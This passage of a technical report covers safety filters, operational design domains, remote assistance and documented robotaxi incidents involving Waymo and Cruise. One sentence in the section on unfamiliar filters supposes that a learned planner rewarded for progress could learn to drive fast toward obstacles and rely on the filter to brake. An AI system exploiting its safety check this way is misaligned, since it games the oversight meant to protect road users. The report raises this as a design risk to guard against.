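| Pass through the empty oncoming lane | 0 | 0 m | 3 s | 4 s |

Under the rulebook, the car moves into the oncoming lane. If the developer ranked not crossing solid lines above avoiding standing water, the car would stop in its lane with its front wheels in the water. A filter that treated every rule as absolute would reject every trajectory and need a separate backup. But a strict ranking can also give silly results, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a centimetre of water, unless the developer allows small violations.

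Both methods need conditions that a program can evaluate, and neither provides a formula for a police officer's gesture. Zheng and colleagues find this same pattern across the research, with engineers typically using formal guarantees for physical hazards but relying heavily on tests for situations that are unfamiliar or depend on meaning.

### Limits inside the planner

Developers can also design the planner itself to stay within limits, most simply by penalising violations during training. This discourages violations but does not rule them out. If passing a slow van earns one point and a collision loses 200, passing raises the planner's score on average whenever the chance of a collision is below 0.5%.

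A penalty also covers only what the developer can measure. *GRID-Planner* (2026) uses separate rewards for safety, rules and comfort. Its diagnostic test for the rules measures how far the car strays from its lane or route, but does not separately cover red lights because the data on traffic signals was too limited. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trained a planner to correct its own proposals, with rewards for safety and progress. This reduced collisions by more than 20% in one simulator. In another, it lowered the collision rate but did slightly worse on other measures.

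Constrained training sets a limit on the expected cost instead of adding a penalty to the reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

The constraint applies to the average over training trips, so it does not limit any single trip. If the cost $c_t$ counts seconds outside the ODD and the limit $d$ is 0.1 seconds per trip, the planner could comply by spending 100 seconds outside on one trip in 1,000 and none on the others.

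A constraint on the output is firmer. If the network produces a number $z$ and the planned speed is

$$v=\frac{45}{1+e^{-z}}$$

then the planner can never plan to exceed 45 miles an hour, whatever it has learned. This works well for speed and poorly for standing water, because no simple formula separates the trajectories that avoid water from those that enter it. A planner trained to take the current limits as an input can serve several ODDs, but it may ignore them in a situation unlike its training data.

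Ku and Lyu compared limits inside the planner with limits applied afterwards. Their base model, DiffusionPlanner, starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a trajectory. They took the 68 scenarios in one nuPlan test set in which it collided, and added different forms of protection:

| Protection | When it acts | Collision rate | Driving score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0.00 |
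| Guidance away from other cars | During refinement | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, best of three versions | During refinement | 78.57% | 0.15 |
| MPC-CBF, which may brake and steer | Afterwards | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser, which changes only speed | Afterwards | 16.91% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser, which changes only speed | At every step of refinement | 10.29% | 0.59 |

Correcting the trajectory at every step helped, but the type of correction mattered much more. PC-Diffuser keeps the planned path and changes only how fast the car follows it. In one example, MPC-CBF steered into the oncoming lane to avoid a collision, while PC-Diffuser waited for the traffic to pass and then turned.

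The scenarios exaggerate the benefit, since any change to a planner can look good on the cases in which it crashed. The full set is a fairer test, and there PC-Diffuser raised the average driving score from 0.83 to 0.88. On a separate set of hard scenarios, it raised the score from 0.69 to 0.78. Speed is a bigger obstacle to using the full version in a car. The full version takes five times as long as the base planner and produces only two plans a second, so a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres between plans. The version that acts only afterwards takes 1.5 times as long as the base planner.

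### Collisions, progress and interventions

A filter that always brakes will prevent many collisions, so a test also has to measure progress. Bansal and colleagues tested filters on TransFuser++ in the CARLA simulator. They recorded the planner's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the planner had failed to detect it. Each system drove ten times in each situation:

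| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Filter that can only brake to a stop | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Filter that also uses lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The plain filter prevented every collision but stopped the car for obstacles that were not in its way. When given lane positions, the filter often only released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. It still slowed the car, and successful trips took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

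When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car did not complete the route with either filter, because each run ended as soon as the car stopped. Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately in nuPlan with a different planner, because TransFuser++ cannot accept new constraints. Given the obstacle's position, that planner changed lanes early enough to finish 29 of 39 runs.

A filter can also help a car get further along its route. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a layer that refines trajectories from VAD, an end-to-end model, and tested it on 220 simulated routes. Route completion rose by 15.8 percentage points, and collisions fell from 117 to 97. Because the cars drove about a fifth farther, the collision rate fell more sharply, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, which is still far too high for real streets.

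The layer includes a geometric collision test. On the first 36 routes, removing this test increased collisions from 10 to 17 and changed the distance driven by less than 0.2%. The test barely reduced progress here, probably because the layer could choose another trajectory instead of stopping.

### A correct check on the wrong scene

A safety checker can apply its rule correctly and still approve a trajectory that leads to a collision if its input is wrong. PC-Diffuser, for example, checks only the road users that the planner predicts will come close to the car. If the planner wrongly predicts that a cyclist will turn away, the checker may leave the cyclist out.

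Bansal and colleagues give their checker its own lidar-based obstacle detector, which uses geometry rather than a learned model. It guarantees detection of an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y\ge kx+b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose $k=0.01$ and $b=0.1$ metres. The detector is then sure to find an object 40 centimetres high within 30 metres. The robotaxi needs 29.1 metres to respond and stop from 15 m/s on the dry road, but 39.8 metres on the wet one, so it would have to drive more slowly in the wet.

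They also prove when a checker may use information from the learned system. It may use lane positions because, in TransFuser++, lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. It may not use the output of an earlier stage that feeds the planner's obstacle detector, because one fault could affect both the planner and the checker. Suppose a fault in that stage has corrupted the planner's detector. If the detector's error has a 90% chance of reaching the final plan, and the fault has a 50% chance of also corrupting the checker, the chance of an unsafe plan is 45%. With a separate checker, it would be zero in their model. Waymo's decoder raises the same concern because it serves both the planner and the trajectory check.

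The guarantee assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic, which is common on city streets, as an open problem. A detector of raised objects would also miss a flooded road.

### Driving with an unfamiliar filter

A safety filter changes which situations the planner encounters. If the planner learned from human driving and the filter makes the car brake or swerve in ways that human drivers rarely did, errors can compound as they do in imitation learning, except that the filter causes the first deviation.

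PC-Diffuser offers some evidence that correcting a trajectory only once, after planning, may gradually take the car into harder situations. The filter has to relax a condition when no speed meets them all. Over whole drives, the version that corrects only after planning relaxed a condition about 2.5 percentage points more often than the full version did at its first refinement step. At the very start of the drives, the difference was only 0.65 points. Ku and Lyu conclude that repeated correction leads to safer driving over time.

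Developers can train the planner with the filter switched on, so that it learns to continue after an intervention. But a planner rewarded for progress may learn to drive fast towards obstacles because the filter always brakes in time. Penalising each intervention would discourage this. Developers would also have to retest the planner after changing the filter, for example by lengthening the following distance in rain.

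### Safe now, with no way to continue

A trajectory can pass every collision check and still leave the car unable to continue within its ODD. For example, if the robotaxi turns into a clear one-way street whose only exit lies across the service boundary, it will later have to leave its ODD or stop.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, check for such problems before the car acts on a command. Their system predicts the car's physical state $\hat x$ and its progress through the trip $\hat z$ for the next $H$ steps, and accepts the command only if

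$$(\hat x_{t+k},\hat z_{t+k})\in\mathcal S_p\cap\mathcal S_m,\qquad k=1,\dots,H$$

The set $\mathcal S_p$ contains the physically safe states, and $\mathcal S_m$ contains the states from which the car can still pass its required checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and finish within its remaining budget. If a predicted state is outside either set, the car slows down and keeps to its lane.

They tested the system in a simplified highway simulator by inserting faulty commands, such as ones that skipped a checkpoint or entered a restricted region. Each method drove 108 times:

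| Monitor | Trips completed | Restricted-region violations | Fallbacks per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, physical safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Trip conditions, current state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Physical safety and trip conditions, looking ahead | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The restricted regions resemble the geographic part of an ODD, and the Simplex filter did nothing to keep the car out of them. A collision filter therefore cannot replace an ODD check. Checking trip conditions only in the current state did not help either, because the monitor often reacted too late to recover.

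In a smaller test of 36 trips per method with a learned controller, the full system raised the share of trips completed from 28% to 75%. Looking four steps ahead worked about as well as looking eight. At four steps, the system rejected 8% of workable commands on trips without inserted faults.

The full system still failed on 30 trips, 24 of which involved a failure of physical safety. The fallback had started on all 30 but did not prevent the failures. Many of them occurred in dense traffic, where slowing down in the lane left the car with few ways to recover.

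## How do operators keep vehicles inside the domain and stop them at its edge?

Operators keep robotaxis inside the ODD largely through controls outside the planner. They limit where the cars may go, remove risky roads from the map, cap speeds and suspend service before a storm. These changes can take effect within hours because the planner stays the same. A car that still reaches the edge of its ODD during a trip must drive on briefly, take another route, pull over or stop in its lane. Remote staff can advise it, but they rarely drive it. Stopping is also risky, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or a tram, and many cars may stop at once.

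### Limits outside the planner

Operators can exclude individual roads from the route search, as well as everything beyond the service boundary. After one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo limited access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur, Transport Topics reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes this as a change to the approved scope of operation, made through weather-related controls and new maps. With both tools, an operator could keep a low-lying road open on dry days and close it when heavy rain is likely.

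Each control has a drawback, as these examples for the invented robotaxi show:

| Control | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Service boundary | Remove a district | Cars already there need a way out |
| Routing map | Remove a low-lying road during heavy rain | Cars use other roads more, some with harder junctions |
| Speed cap | Lower the limit in moderate rain from 30 to 25 mph | Other traffic may approach quickly from behind |
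| Weather hold | Accept no new trips after a flood warning | Water may arrive before the warning |
| Smaller fleet | Recall half the cars before a storm | Passengers wait longer |
| Suspension | Recall every car | Clearing the streets takes time |

Two recalls show how quickly an operator can apply such limits. According to NHTSA, every affected vehicle had the interim limits by 20 April 2026, the day of the San Antonio incident. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

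Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to keep cars out of closed construction zones, according to NHTSA. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported the freeway pause on 25 May. The cars received the new software between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, at least three weeks after the pause began for the first car and five weeks for the last.

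Retraining a planner can take longer than other software fixes because the developer has to collect or simulate examples, train the model, test it again throughout the ODD and install it. Adding a limit to the ODD requires less evidence, since a planner that drives safely in every condition in the ODD also does so in any smaller set of those conditions.

A smaller operational design domain can have a higher crash rate. Suppose a robotaxi drives half its miles on fast roads, where it has one crash per million miles, and half on side streets, where it has three. It averages two crashes per million miles. If the operator removes the fast roads from the domain and the car drives the same total distance on side streets, the average rises to three.

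### Deciding when to suspend service

AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather. How early the company acts depends on which of these triggers a pause. In December 2025 it paused service in San Francisco after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Waiting for a warning would have been too late in Atlanta the following May, when a Waymo car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, as CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reports. Waymo then took its cars off Atlanta's streets and paused service in Texas based on a forecast.

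Waymo did not always act that early afterwards. On 18 November 2026 it suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., after heavy rain had flooded streets. Two of its cars blocked traffic in the water that day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Five days later, after talks with the city, the company stopped service at 4 a.m. ahead of forecast storms. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that it planned to return gradually as the weather improved.

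An operator can weigh the cost of a pause, $C$, against the expected harm of staying open. If $p$ is the chance that a car drives into a flood and $L$ is the resulting harm, a pause is worthwhile when

$$pL > C$$

If being caught in rain would do 50 times as much harm as a pause, the operator should pause whenever the chance of rain exceeds 2%. When the chance is just above 2%, about 98% of pauses would prove unnecessary. Frequent pauses on days that stay dry therefore don't show that the operator chose the wrong threshold.

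Getting a fleet off the streets also takes time. Suppose a city has 300 robotaxis and its depots can admit two a minute. The last car would arrive after two and a half hours, even if none had a passenger to drop off first. With 30 minutes' warning of a flood, only 60 cars would get in, and the other 240 would need safe places to park.

### An exit during a trip

A hold cannot cover every sudden change, so the car must also be able to respond on its own. It can drive on briefly if the condition is about to end, as with a short stretch of worn lane markings. It can reroute if it learns of a problem early, for example from a report of road works two streets ahead. Pulling over takes the car out of traffic but requires a free space and enough control to reach it. Stopping in the lane is the best choice if the steering is failing or there is deep water just ahead.

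The cause of a minimal risk manoeuvre matters because it determines what the car can still do. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 causes in three groups: failures inside the ODD, ODD limits, and events the designers did not consider. It also reports that stopping in a lane is usually less dangerous in a city than on a motorway, because speed differences are smaller and city drivers are more used to stationary cars.

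The comparison also depends on time. Let $r_d$ be the risk per second of driving outside the ODD and $r_s$ the risk per second of standing in the lane. If a parking bay is much safer than either, the car should drive on to it when

$$r_d t_d < r_s t_s$$

where $t_d$ is the time it would drive outside the ODD and $t_s$ the time it would otherwise block the lane.

Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 13 metres per second (29 mph) in moderate rain, and its monitor predicts that the rain will pass the limit of 7.6 mm/h in 20 seconds:

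| Time | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The monitor raises the alert |
| 2 s | 26 m | The car picks a parking bay 150 m from where it was at the alert, notifies remote staff and starts to slow |
| 7 s | 79 m | It reaches 8 metres per second |
| 10 s | 103 m | It detects a van in the bay and picks another, at 270 m |
| 20 s | 183 m | The rain passes the limit, and the car exits its ODD |
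| 33 s | 270 m | It stops in the free bay |

If the first bay had been empty, the car would have stopped after about 18 seconds, inside its ODD. When it detects the van, it could stop in its lane within four seconds and remain inside the ODD. Driving to the second bay takes it outside the ODD for about 13 seconds.

If a car stopped in the lane would wait 15 minutes for recovery, driving on to the second bay is safer unless each second of driving in the heavier rain is about 70 times as dangerous as each second stopped in the lane. That seems unlikely if the rain is only slightly over the limit. If the second bay were beyond a flooded dip, stopping in the lane would be safer.

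The car does not wait for remote staff to answer, because it would travel up to 13 metres in each second of delay. It keeps a verified stopping trajectory ready throughout, in case another road user blocks the way. That trajectory protects against a collision but may end in the middle of a junction, so choosing a good place to stop is a separate decision.

### Leaving the stopped state

EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a person on board or a remote operator confirms that the cause has gone. The robotaxi in the bay could wait until its monitor clears the rain alert and then send a request to rejoin traffic.

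Kröger and Brettin found much less guidance for a car whose problem persists. An operator can leave it where it is, move it slowly to a better place or return it to traffic with reduced capability. Moving it can make things worse, because the connection may fail halfway or a damaged car may swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may also not expect it to move.

Up to eight knowledgeable participants worked through five causes, using yes-or-no questions about what could happen next. In most cases the car could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its design. These results are expert judgements about private cars, not measurements from a robotaxi fleet, but they show why a developer should plan the recovery as carefully as the stop.

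### Advice and remote driving

J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that cannot manage a situation, and the ADS continues to drive. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the driving task in real time. For example, a remote assistant might suggest a path around a fallen tree, while a remote driver would steer the car around it.

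In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise. The table combines letters from four companies that carry passengers with further answers in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Delays are one-way, in milliseconds (ms):

| Company | Remote staff | Delay | Authority |
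|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 on duty at a time, from a workforce split between the US and the Philippines | Median 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for those abroad | Advice, including suggested paths |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto, number not given | Not disclosed | Advice, changes of path, and remote driving as a last resort |
| Zoox | Several US centres, number not given | Worst case 333 ms | Advice, including suggested paths |
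| May Mobility | A small team in Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Suggests or approves manoeuvres |

According to Tesla's letter, staff can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this capability only in training.

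A delay of 250 ms is short compared with the time a person needs to look at a scene and reply. Waymo states in its letter that the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds" and that remote assistance is not meant to prevent collisions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research finding that a delay of 300 ms could make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has set a comparable threshold for remote assistance.

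Bad advice may be a bigger problem than delay. All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A collision check alone might not have rejected that advice, because the path past the bus could have been clear.

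None of the companies disclosed how often remote staff help, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reported. Waymo treats the figure as confidential but says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Without the figure, an outsider cannot tell how much of an ODD the ADS handles alone. A city may look like part of a car's ODD even if the car needs advice at every unusual junction.

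The number of staff also limits how many cars can operate. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, adds staff or moves requests to another centre.

### A domain for remote operation

Waymo and Zoox both say that their cars can pull over without a connection. Pulling over may be hardest in the places where the cars most need remote advice. For example, a remote operator might guide a robotaxi between the cones at road works that are outside its ODD. If the connection fails halfway through, the ADS must stop on its own in conditions it was not designed for.

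In May 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposed a limit that addresses this problem. It would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. If $R$ is the set of conditions in which remote operation works and $M$ the set in which the vehicle can stop safely by itself, the remote domain is

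$$D_{\text{remote}} = R\cap M$$

The ADS's own ODD must also lie within $M$. In the paper's example, the ADS can drive on a highway in dry weather but not in rain. A remote operator may take over in rain, because the vehicle can still stop safely. Neither the ADS nor the operator can handle snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer but not in winter. If the car could not stop by itself in snow, the proposal would exclude snow no matter how well an operator could steer.

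The rule applies to advice as well as remote driving. It also removes the need to prove that a mobile network will never fail, which is probably impossible. But it moves the difficulty to the stopping system, which must perceive the road works and find a safe path through them. The proposal acknowledges that such a system is itself Level 4 automation and suggests building it separately from the ADS. Braking in a straight line would not be safe enough, because earlier simulations by some of the same researchers showed a high risk of a rear-end collision on an urban road.

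The proposal is a design argument and has not yet been tested on the road. Its main consequence for a learned planner is that training must include stopping in places where the planner is not allowed to drive alone, as well as following advice through road works.

### When stopping causes harm

A stopped car can endanger people even though it is unlikely to hit anyone. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting, and first responders had to move the robotaxi. San Francisco's transport agency reported in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars.

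A car should not stop in some places, such as on a railway crossing. Suppose the tracks and their safety margin are 15 metres wide and the robotaxi is 5 metres long. At 5 metres per second, it needs four seconds to clear them. If it exits its ODD halfway across, it should drive on for two more seconds. It should also not enter until there is room on the far side and its monitor predicts no need to stop within those four seconds.

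Stops are harder to manage when one cause affects many cars. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. Semafor reported that at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, and a power cut in San Francisco had halted Waymo cars the previous December.

Remote staff can become a bottleneck in such an event. If 300 cars each need five minutes of help, 70 people could finish in 25 minutes, provided all were free and qualified. If only half were qualified, it would take 45 minutes. An ambulance behind one of those cars would need the car to move much sooner.

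Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars choose stopping places that keep lanes and ramps clear, plan a path for emergency vehicles, and understand instructions from responders. They also support remote guidance. The researchers' cases come from news reports, hearings and public records, so they show that harmful stops happen but not at what rate. A city would need to know that rate, and how many crashes stopping prevents, before deciding that cars stop too often.

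Understanding a police officer's instructions remains difficult for the reasons given earlier, but operators can already mark crossings, tram tracks and fire station exits as no-stopping areas. Kröger and Brettin go further and suggest excluding a road from the ODD if a minimal risk manoeuvre there would end in an unacceptable position, even if the car can drive along it. A long bridge without a shoulder might have to be excluded under this rule. The rule would reduce dangerous stops, but excluding one bridge could cut a service area in two.

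The most practical measure for a whole fleet is to reduce the number of cars on the road before a foreseeable event. This doesn't help with a sudden software fault, so operators also need a way for cars to get off the road without individual advice.

### Widening the domain

An operator can restrict an ODD first and investigate afterwards, but it needs evidence before widening one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* summarises a procedure that Hans and colleagues developed in 2023 for adding a region to a remotely driven service:

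1. Check the region's features, such as its speed limits.
2. Predict how often the connection will fail there.
3. Test whether the connection, the vehicle system and the remote operators are ready.
4. Add the region and monitor it for changes.
5. If something changes, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk state until someone has assessed the change.

To raise the rain limit from 7.6 to 10 mm/h, a robotaxi developer would need more evidence about the planner. It could start with simulation and trips with a safety driver, then allow driverless trips without passengers on a few streets with plenty of parking bays. Besides ordinary driving, the tests should cover the monitor, the braking assumptions in the safety filter and how the vehicle stops when rain reaches the new limit.

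Changing one attribute at a time makes a failure easier to explain, but the developer still has to test combinations, such as heavier rain on unlit streets, before using a simple checklist that permits driving in them.

Waymo expanded into Denver with a launch in September 2026 and was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its general safety evidence came from other places. Waymo reported in a February letter that its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. That record supports the planner's competence on ordinary city streets, but it is weak evidence about how the planner would handle a Denver blizzard. Waymo's new Ojai taxi, which the company built to cope better with adverse conditions, would also need its own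 winter tests.

Regulators can also take away permission to use a type of road. By the end of June 2026, every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had software meant to keep it out of closed freeway construction zones. In November, California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways after incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, and Waymo withdrew from freeways in every state.

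## What have incidents on city streets shown?

In several of the best-documented incidents, a robotaxi detected a hazard and then responded badly. One slowed for floodwater but then drove into it, and others stopped for school buses but set off too soon. Sometimes stopping as a fallback caused the harm, as when stationary cars blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut. Some problems returned after Waymo changed its software or narrowed its ODD. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, and it rarely shows whether a learned component was at fault.

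### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, AccuWeather reports. Four days later Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy.

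According to the report, on faster roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Speed may help to explain this. With a half-second response and wet-road braking of 4 m/s², a car needs about 49 metres to stop from 40 mph, compared with 21 metres from 25 mph. Water is also hard to recognise at a distance. But Waymo's wording, that the car "proceeded at reduced speed", suggests that it had room to stop but continued.

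Waymo set new limits that day on fast roads at risk of flooding, which suggests that the ODD had also been too wide. The car may therefore have been inside its ODD as it approached the water.

In May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file an amended report describing the final remedy. As of late November, neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have announced a final remedy. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) mentions a software update, but the recall report lists only weather controls and new maps.

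Even with those limits in place, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove through flooded roads several times on 20 May and then left its passenger, a journalist, stranded, according to AccuWeather. The interim limits applied to faster roads, so they may not have covered the streets on her route.

### Stranded in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, the centre of San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before suspending service, but the mayor said that at least five of its cars had stopped in flooded streets. One stood at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the shallowest water, holding up other traffic.

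A passenger said that staff tried for half an hour to move her car at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue before they got it into the right-hand lane remotely. It is unclear whether they sent the car guidance or drove it themselves. Waymo had said in February that it has no remote drivers.

A limit on rain rate would have been a poor guide to flooding that day. Spread over 24 hours, 58.7 millimetres is 2.4 mm/h, which BSI would call light rain. If it had all fallen steadily over eight hours, the rate would have been 7.3 mm/h, still within the invented robotaxi's limit of 7.6 mm/h. The heaviest rain fell in the morning and probably exceeded that limit for a time, but streets flood when water builds up faster than the drains can remove it. An ODD for a city that floods needs a condition for accumulated rain or standing water.

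Some of the San Francisco cars caused trouble by stopping, which is what the San Antonio car should have done. Engadget describes the stopped cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to cross the water. If they stopped out of caution, making them less cautious would clear more junctions but put more cars into deep water. Turning around or taking another street would be better, but the car has to recognise the water while it still has room to do so.

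### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's city services also used freeways, where road works led to another recall in June 2026. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger on another drive through road works that month recalled that the car "sped up" with signs, lights and police in the distance.

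The 13 entries happened on only three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers vary. A warning from the first car could have kept the others out, but only if that car or someone watching it had recognised the error.

Waymo said its cars entered freeway construction zones in May because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error, like a rulebook with its rules in the wrong order, and the second is a detection failure. The remedy addressed both by making the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

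The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The California DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November. To get it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

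Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative source, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The first remedy clearly did not end such incidents, but determining whether it made them rarer would require the freeway mileage before and after June.

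### School buses

In the United States, a school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers generally have to wait while it does. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's unusually detailed explanation.

After a software release in August 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. Waymo had designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem before, but the release changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

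An old feature became dangerous because the predictions it relied on had changed. Retraining a model carries the same risk. It is unclear from the report whether the new prediction method was learned.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after that date. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not see every violation.

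The update could have worked as intended without preventing every violation, because cars can pass school buses for different reasons. One car did so after a remote assistant gave it the bad advice mentioned earlier. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's original investigation, the car pulled out of a side street and drove across the front of the bus.

### An officer out of sight

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned police directing traffic. AutoSpies describes the 8 May crash that led to the recall. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's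 directions before something blocked its view. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash.

This car apparently interpreted the officer's gesture correctly, which is difficult, but wrongly treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer. An ODD monitor with a yes-or-no attribute for an officer in the road could have made the same error if the attribute had switched to "no" when a passing lorry hid the officer.

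The bus and officer cases have a similar form, because the car stopped correctly and then left too soon. With the temporal operator $\mathbf U$, meaning "until", a safety filter could apply one rule to both:

$$\mathbf G\,\bigl(\text{stopped for a signal}\Rightarrow(\text{stopped}\;\mathbf U\;\text{released})\bigr)$$

A car stopped for a school bus is released when the bus's lights are off and its stop arm is back in. A car stopped by an officer is released by a new gesture, but the officer may walk away without giving one. The car would then wait forever unless it asked a remote assistant, who could also make a mistake.

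### Stops that caused harm

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left 130,000 customers without electricity and many junctions without working traffic lights. KTVU describes videos in which some Waymo cars put on their hazard lights and stopped abruptly before a junction, while others stopped in the middle of one, forcing drivers to go around them. The mayor asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. According to second-hand figures from the news aggregator Head Topics, in *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*, the stationary cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

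When hundreds of cars wait at dark signals across a city, they block the streets that fire engines need, even though waiting is cautious for each car on its own. The invented robotaxi's ODD has no condition for traffic lights, so the car would still be inside its ODD during a daytime power cut. After sunset, the loss of street lamps could reduce the light to below 1 lux and put the whole fleet outside its ODD at once.

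The most serious case of a harmful fallback happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors then owned. The robotaxi braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

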